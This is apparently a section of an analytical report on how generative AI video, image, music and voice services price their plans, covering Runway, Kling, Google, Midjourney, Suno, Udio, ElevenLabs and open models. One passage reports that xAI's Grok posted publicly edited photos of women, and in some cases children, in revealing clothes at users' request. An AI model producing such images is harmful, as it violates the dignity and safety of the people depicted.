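Until 1 June 2026, Runway sold a plan called Unlimited for $95 a month. Subscribers could make as many clips as they liked without spending credits, but at what Runway called a relaxed rate, which meant longer waits at busy times and a limit on how many jobs they could run at once, according to Runway's *Unlimited plan details (Legacy)* (2026). The plan also included 2,250 credits for faster generation. Google's Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 models always required credits, presumably because Runway has to pay Google for each use.

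The queues let Runway delay unlimited requests until quiet times, and subscribers who needed a clip quickly could spend credits to get it. But a heavy user could still request clips all month for the same $95.

On 1 June, Runway stopped selling Unlimited and introduced Max at the same price. Max includes 9,500 credits, but subscribers can't generate without using credits. Runway (2026) said it made the change because relaxed speeds often led to queues and its heaviest users, especially those making videos for clients, needed speed. According to Runway's *Why does Explore Mode sometimes move faster or slower?*, the company planned to move existing subscribers to Max on 1 September. It later postponed the move to 30 November. Monthly subscribers who did nothing would move automatically. Annual subscribers could take a refund for their remaining months or accept bonus credits.

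Whether a subscriber gains depends on how much video they make. The 9,500 credits cover about 79 ten-second Gen-4.5 clips a month. Someone who makes fewer than that gets them faster for the same money. A subscriber who used to make 200 clips a month without credits would now need 24,000 credits. If extra credits cost one cent each, as they do for developers, their monthly bill would rise from $95 to $240.

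Runway briefly brought back unlimited use as a promotion. From 7 to 13 August 2026, Max subscribers could use Seedance 2.5 without limit on its website, according to the promotion's terms. Because the offer lasted only a week, Runway could predict its cost far better than that of a permanent plan. The offer also gave Unlimited subscribers a reason to move to Max early.

Runway added a plan for groups on 4 September. Its *Introducing Team Plan* (2026) describes shared projects and a single balance of credits that everyone draws on. Each seat adds 6,900 credits, according to Runway's *How do credits work*. One person's unused credits can cover a colleague's heavy use, so customers waste fewer credits and Runway has to generate more of the video it has sold.

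Outsiders can't easily judge how much these plans earn. Runway advertises more than 60 million "creators" on its pricing page, but that number doesn't separate subscribers from people who may have used their 125 free credits and left.

### Kling and Google

Kuaishou also sells Kling directly, and charges more for better output. Sacra's *Kling Passes Compute Costs to Users* puts the cheapest plan at about $10 a month and the price of video at 6 credits a second for silent 720p, rising to 12 for 1080p with sound. Subscribers who want longer or sharper clips therefore use up their credits sooner and pay more of what the clips cost to make. Runway's developer prices also rise with sound, from 9 to 13 cents a second for the standard version of Kling 3.0.

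Google used to charge for video in a similar way. Its $19.99 AI Pro plan included 1,000 credits a month, and a clip took 20 credits on the fast version of Veo 3.1 or 100 on the high-quality version, according to *Error message*, a thread on Google's developer forum. A fast clip therefore cost about 40 cents and a high-quality one about $2.

Google began to change this on 20 May 2026, when it introduced limits based on how much computing each request takes, according to a notice that a subscriber quoted in *Usage limits in gemini ai pro* (2026). The limits applied first to the Gemini app and were being extended to other products, starting with the video tool Flow and the programming tool Antigravity. In the Gemini app, the limit resets every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly maximum. Subscribers can buy credits to continue, but they can no longer work out how many clips their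 fee will buy by dividing a monthly allowance by a fixed number of credits per clip.

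## Images, music and voice: what subscribers pay for

Video services charge mainly for computing, because every clip is expensive to make. Images, songs and speech cost much less to produce, and most services let people make some for free. The cheapest paid plans still cost about $6 to $10 a month. Subscribers are partly paying for things that take hardly any extra computing, such as the right to sell a song, download a file or keep an image private.

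### Six services compared

Midjourney generates images, and so does Firefly, from the design software company Adobe. Suno and Udio make whole songs, including vocals, from a written description. ElevenLabs turns text into speech. The table includes ChatGPT, a general assistant, because it also makes images.

These are US list prices for individuals who pay monthly. They date from autumn 2026, except Adobe's, which date from 2025. Midjourney's come from CostBench's *All Midjourney Plans & Pricing*, Udio's from Toolradar's *Udio Pricing 2026* (2026), and ElevenLabs' from its own page, *Flexible pricing for your needs*.

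| Service | Free offer at launch | Free offer later | Monthly price | Unit sold | Do unused units carry over? | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | About 25 images (2022) | None on the main service | $10 to $120 | Fast computing time | No | All plans, but large companies need Pro or Mega |
| Adobe Firefly | Free test version (2023) | A few credits a month | From $9.99 | Credits | No | Yes, except for test features |
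| ChatGPT images | About three a day (2025) | A limited number | From $8 | Images within the plan's quota | No | Yes |
| Suno | 50 credits a day (2023) | 50 credits a day, few or no downloads | $10 or $30 | Credits and downloads | No | Only songs downloaded on a paid plan |
| Udio | Up to 1,200 songs a month (2024) | 10 credits a day plus 100 a month, no downloads | $10 or $30 | Credits | No | None |
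| ElevenLabs | 10,000 characters a month (2023) | 10,000 credits a month | From $6 | Credits | Yes, for two months | Paid plans only |

All six sell subscriptions with quotas, the most common arrangement in Gupta's study. Because unused quotas expire, people whose work is uneven effectively pay more for what they use. Midjourney's $30 Standard plan covers roughly 900 images a month. A designer who needs 900 images one month and none the next pays $60, or almost 7 cents an image instead of 3.3, unless they cancel in between. Extra credits bought separately last longer. Udio's never expire, and neither do Suno's, though Suno lets only current subscribers spend them.

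### Paying for rights, privacy and clean copies

Midjourney's prices show unusually clearly what subscribers pay for computing and what they pay for privacy. The Basic plan includes about 3.3 hours of fast computing time for $10 a month, or $3 an hour. The other plans cost $2 an hour: 15 hours for $30, 30 hours for $60 and 60 hours for $120. Other people can see images made on the two cheaper plans, because Stealth Mode, which hides them, comes only with the $60 Pro plan and the $120 Mega plan. A subscriber who needs only 15 hours therefore pays an extra $30 a month for privacy. People in Zou's survey would have paid $2.97 a month to keep their chats out of AI training, but Midjourney is selling to professionals with clients, who have more to lose from exposure.

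Midjourney also ties its commercial licence to the buyer's size. According to Banani's *Once Free, But Now Midjourney Pricing is Complicated*, every plan includes commercial rights that continue after the subscription ends, but companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue have to buy the Pro or Mega plan. This rule is price discrimination, because generating an image costs Midjourney the same for a large company as for a student.

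Google has charged for images without a visible watermark. When it released its Nano Banana Pro image model in November 2025, it put one on images made by free users and by subscribers to its $19.99 plan, but not on those made by subscribers to its $249.99 plan. All the images had an invisible watermark that identifies them as AI-generated.

Some small customers may pay ElevenLabs only for a commercial licence. The free plan's 10,000 credits cover about ten minutes of speech, enough to generate a two-minute advertising voiceover several times. But Toolradar reports that free users get no commercial rights and have to credit ElevenLabs in anything they publish, so anyone making an advertisement has to buy the $6 Starter plan.

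A company may be able to charge professionals more by selling commercial rights rather than better quality. In the earlier invented example, the free chatbot was useful to professionals, so the company could charge them only $20 for the paid one instead of $25. If they can't legally use the free version for work, it may be worth nothing to them, and the company could charge the full $25. The restriction doesn't affect hobbyists who don't plan to publish, so the free version can stay good enough to attract them.

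Licences are hard to enforce because a song made on a free plan sounds the same as a licensed one. Suno's terms now let the company mark each song with the plan it came from and whether the user had permission to download it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Distributors could reject unlicensed songs if they were able to read the mark.

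### Udio without downloads

Record companies have influenced music subscriptions more than computing costs have. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in 2024, alleging that both had trained their models on copyrighted recordings. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and Suno with Warner a month later, and both settlements changed what subscribers could do with their songs.

Udio had already narrowed its free version once. During its test period in April 2024, people could make up to 1,200 songs a month free. According to The Decoder's *AI music app Udio rolls out new features and subscription plan*, its first Standard plan cost $10 a month for 1,200 credits, enough for about 1,200 half-minute clips. That was roughly what people had been getting free.

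On the day of the Universal deal, Udio switched off all downloads. In *A New Era of Music*, its chief executive, Sanchez, called this "a significant sacrifice" for users. In return, Udio doubled the Standard plan's allowance to 2,400 credits a month, raised the Pro plan's from 4,800 to 6,000, and gave every subscriber a one-time 1,000 credits, according to its *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership*.

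Udio's *Credits and credit limits* lists a song just over two minutes long at two credits. At that rate, the $10 plan went from 600 songs a month to 1,200, cutting the price per song from 1.7 cents to 0.8 cents. Bloomberg's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that subscribers were furious anyway. They could no longer put their songs on streaming services or use them in their own videos. Their anger suggests that many were paying for more than the ability to generate music. Angry posts don't show how many subscribers cancelled, and Udio hasn't published a figure.

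Udio still charges $10 and $30 a month for songs that subscribers can't take out of its app. It also offers a seven-day trial of Standard, but the trial includes no more credits than the free plan. According to Udio's *The subscription trial*, anyone who doesn't cancel in time pays for a full year at once, unless they switched to monthly billing beforehand. The annual price is $96.

### Suno's price per song

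Suno still allows downloads but has limited them since 3 September 2026, a change it announced on 10 August in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Pro subscribers can now download 20 songs a month and Premier subscribers 60; neither plan had a limit before. Free users, who could previously save their songs as MP3 files, now get seven downloads for life, for personal use only.

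The number of songs people can make did not change, so the cap's effect on price is easy to calculate from Suno's figures. Each song uses five credits.

| Plan | Monthly price | Songs it can make | Price per song made | Downloads | Price per song downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 500 | 2 cents | 20 | 50 cents |
| Premier | $30 | 2,000 | 1.5 cents | 60 | 50 cents |

Before September, a Pro subscriber who made and downloaded all 500 songs in a month paid 2 cents per song. The same subscriber can now download only 20, at 50 cents each. But hardly anyone wants 500 finished songs a month. Someone who makes 25 versions of each song and keeps the best still has enough credits for all 20 downloads, so the cap matters only to people who keep more than one version in 25.

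Suno also sells credits separately, at $4 for 500 in the App Store's *Suno* listing, or 4 cents a song. At that price, 20 songs cost 80 cents, and the rest of the $10 fee buys the better models, spare attempts, downloads and the right to sell the results. The number of songs can't be the main attraction, because a free user with 50 credits a day can make about 300 a month, 60% of what Pro allows.

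Suno also sells additional downloads, but Mubert (2026), a rival music service, noted in October that Suno's help pages gave no price for them. Mubert also found that newer free accounts were getting only occasional trial downloads. By November, CostBench's *Suno Free Plan 2026* (2026) listed the free plan as having no monthly downloads.

Suno said it capped downloads to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. Some people had made songs by the thousand, uploaded them to streaming services and collected royalties on artificial plays. The cap would hinder them, but the Warner deal better explains the form it took. Nine months earlier, Warner's announcement of the settlement had already set out monthly download caps for paying users, paid extra downloads and no downloads for free users. Computing costs explain very little, since saving a file costs almost nothing and Suno did not change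 its credit allowances.

The cap also makes Suno harder to leave. It applies to songs made before September, and Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* says that anyone who cancels falls back to the free plan's download limit. A subscriber with 300 songs would need 15 months of Pro or five months of Premier to download them all, which costs $150 either way. Premier's production tool, Suno Studio, has no download cap, so it may be a cheaper way to get the songs out. Annual subscribers had paid in advance for unlimited downloads, and Suno told them they could cancel.

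New models followed on 9 September. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026) announced that free users would get v6-mini while subscribers got two stronger versions, and that Suno would retire its older models. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that Suno had trained the new models on licensed Warner music and on data from its own users. Free users' data therefore helps train the models that subscribers pay for, a more direct use than most chatbot makers describe.

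The commercial licence's value depends on where people can earn money from the songs. On 4 December, YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from payouts from its subscription services. Suno endorsed the decision three days later, according to Boles (2026), in *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge*. The change takes income away from people who subscribed to Suno to release songs for streaming, but doesn't affect someone who needs background music for an advertisement.

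### Voice credits

ElevenLabs sells speech in credits, at a low price per minute. GenCost's *How Many Minutes of Speech Do You Get with ElevenLabs Starter?* (2026) estimates that the $6 Starter plan provides 30 to 40 minutes a month, or 15 to 20 cents a minute. The $22 Creator plan includes 121,000 credits, each about 9% cheaper than on Starter, and adds more accurate voice cloning, in which the software learns to imitate a particular person.

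ElevenLabs relies heavily on introductory prices. Its Starter plan costs $1 for the first month, and its Creator plan costs $11, half the normal price. The company's *ElevenCreative* also advertised a Black Friday sale of up to 55% off, which ended on 1 December.

ElevenLabs also sells music through two products. ElevenMusic, an app for making and sharing songs, has a free version and a $9.99 monthly subscription that is separate from any ElevenLabs plan. ElevenCreative, the company's service for professionals, lets customers spend their credits on music, among other things. White (2026) explains in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* that both use the same technology for different audiences, and that the professional version is meant for uses such as publishing and licensing. A hobbyist who only wants songs may therefore pay more than a small business that buys the Starter plan for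 its commercial licence.

### Evidence that people pay

Suno's subscriptions are the clearest evidence of demand. Warner's chief executive said in September 2026 that Suno had more than 2 million subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). Sacra's *Udio Warner Licensed AI Music Deal* estimates that Suno's revenue had reached $300 million by February, though that figure is probably a run rate.

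The two figures are roughly consistent, though their dates differ by seven months. Dividing $300 million by 2 million subscribers gives $150 a year each, or $12.50 a month. Suno would earn that if about one subscriber in eight were on the $30 Premier plan and the rest paid $10, or if a little over a quarter were on Premier and everyone paid the lower annual rates. If some of the revenue came from extra credits, both shares would be smaller.

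Other companies' figures count different things, and none of them separates individuals who pay for media from everyone else.

| Company | Figure | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Over 2 million subscribers, September 2026 | Warner's chief executive | People on any paid plan |
| Suno | $300 million, February 2026 | Sacra, as an estimate | All revenue, probably as a run rate |
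| Midjourney | About $200 million, 2023 | The Information | Revenue expected for the year |
| ElevenLabs | Over $330 million, end of 2025 | The company | Yearly value of subscriptions and contracts, including businesses |
| Adobe | Over $250 million, September 2025 | The company | Yearly value of its AI-first products, including Firefly and a document assistant |

Midjourney's figure is the strongest evidence that people pay for AI images, because the company had ended its free trial by then and its customers could get free images elsewhere. Its founder, David Holz, had said in 2022 that it was already profitable. Adobe's figure is the weakest evidence, because it includes products that don't generate images.

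Adobe has also collected money for AI from customers who might not have bought it separately. In June 2025 it renamed its main Creative Cloud subscription in North America, added more generative features and raised the price from $59.99 to $69.99 a month. It offered existing subscribers a cheaper version with few AI credits. Microsoft did much the same with Copilot. Higher revenue from such a bundle shows what people will pay to keep Photoshop, but it is weak evidence of what they would pay for Firefly.

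Few controlled studies measure what people would pay for AI images, songs or voices, and none of the companies in the table publishes how long its subscribers stay. Suno's download cap could have driven subscribers away, but two months later few reviewers were still complaining about it. *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page on the software directory Tools.us.org, classified 100 App Store reviews from late October and early November. Eight complained about the cost or about features reserved for subscribers, and three about the latest update. The sample probably misses people who cancelled in September, since they would have left their reviews earlier.

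### Abuse as a reason to end free access

Midjourney ended its free trial in late March 2023, as fake pictures made with it of Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket spread online. Holz blamed a surge in demand and people opening throwaway accounts to get more free images, during a temporary chip shortage, though many people connected the decision to the pictures.

His explanation is more convincing, because charging stops people from collecting free trials but doesn't stop anyone with $10 from making fake pictures of the Pope. In August 2024 Midjourney tried again and gave visitors to its new website about 25 free images. That offer had also ended by June 2026, when Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) found no free plan or trial, although Banani mentions a limited one in the company's Niji Journey phone app.

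ElevenLabs restricted voice cloning to paying customers to curb harmful use. Within days of its launch in January 2023, people were using the feature to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. The company said almost all the malicious content came from free, anonymous accounts. Ordinary text-to-speech has remained free.

A small payment is a weak barrier to abuse, however. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in a fake version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording with ElevenLabs said it cost him $1. A payment does leave a record of who the customer is, which helps to trace abuse.

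xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced the same choice in January 2026. People on the social network X had been asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in revealing clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. X Premium, the usual way to subscribe, cost $8 a month in the United States.

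Abuse explains the timing of X's decision to limit Grok's image-making to subscribers much better than a need to save computing does, since people could still make images without paying on Grok's separate app and website. The limit was a poor remedy, and the British prime minister's office objected that it simply turned unlawful images into a premium service. Within a week, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes, for subscribers as well as free users.

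The xAI limit is therefore poor evidence that free AI images are becoming too expensive to offer. It may still have brought in subscribers, even if xAI imposed it for safety.

### Free images and open models

General assistants are the main free alternative to paid image services. When OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, demand was so high that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's chips were "melting". He promised free users three images a day. OpenAI reported that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week.

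Free images need tighter limits than free text. A month after the launch, OpenAI was charging developers about 4 cents for a medium-quality image. At that price, the first week's images would have cost developers at least $28 million. A free user who made three images a day would use $3.60 worth a month, about seven times the 50 cents that a free text user cost. If a new subscriber is worth $240, as in the earlier example, 1.5% of these users would have to subscribe each month to cover the cost of their images. The company can afford the offer because most people make far fewer images.

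Open-weight image models have no quota at all. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was the first to become popular. FLUX.1, from the German company Black Forest Labs, followed in 2024. Hosting companies charged about a third of a cent per image for the fastest version of FLUX.1, less than a tenth of what Midjourney subscribers pay.

Black Forest Labs also sells rights. Anyone may use its fastest FLUX.1 model commercially, but the company released a stronger one for non-commercial use only and charges businesses for a licence to run it.

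This competition has hardly lowered the list prices of paid services. Midjourney's two cheapest plans still cost $10 and $30, as they did in 2022. Suno charges what it did before its download cap, and the price of Adobe's main bundle has gone up. ElevenLabs' Starter plan now costs $6, up from $5 in the older price list on ElevenLabs' *For Developers*. The company's Creator plan still costs $22 but now includes 121,000 credits instead of 100,000.

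Free image tools haven't pushed subscription prices down, which suggests that subscribers are paying for more than computing. Habit may be part of the reason, since $10 is as standard for a first media subscription as $20 is for a chatbot. But free tools also lack much of what professionals pay for. Adobe advertises Firefly as safe for commercial work because it trained the models on licensed and public-domain images, and it offers some business customers legal protection against copyright claims. People who download an open model have to judge the copyright risk themselves.

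Free competition reached music later, in February 2026, when Google added a tool to its Gemini assistant that makes 30-second tracks. These are too short to replace most of what Suno's subscribers make. Udio, another songwriting service, lets subscribers on its $10 plan make more than twice as many songs as Suno does at the same price, but only Suno's deals with record labels let subscribers keep the files and sell them.
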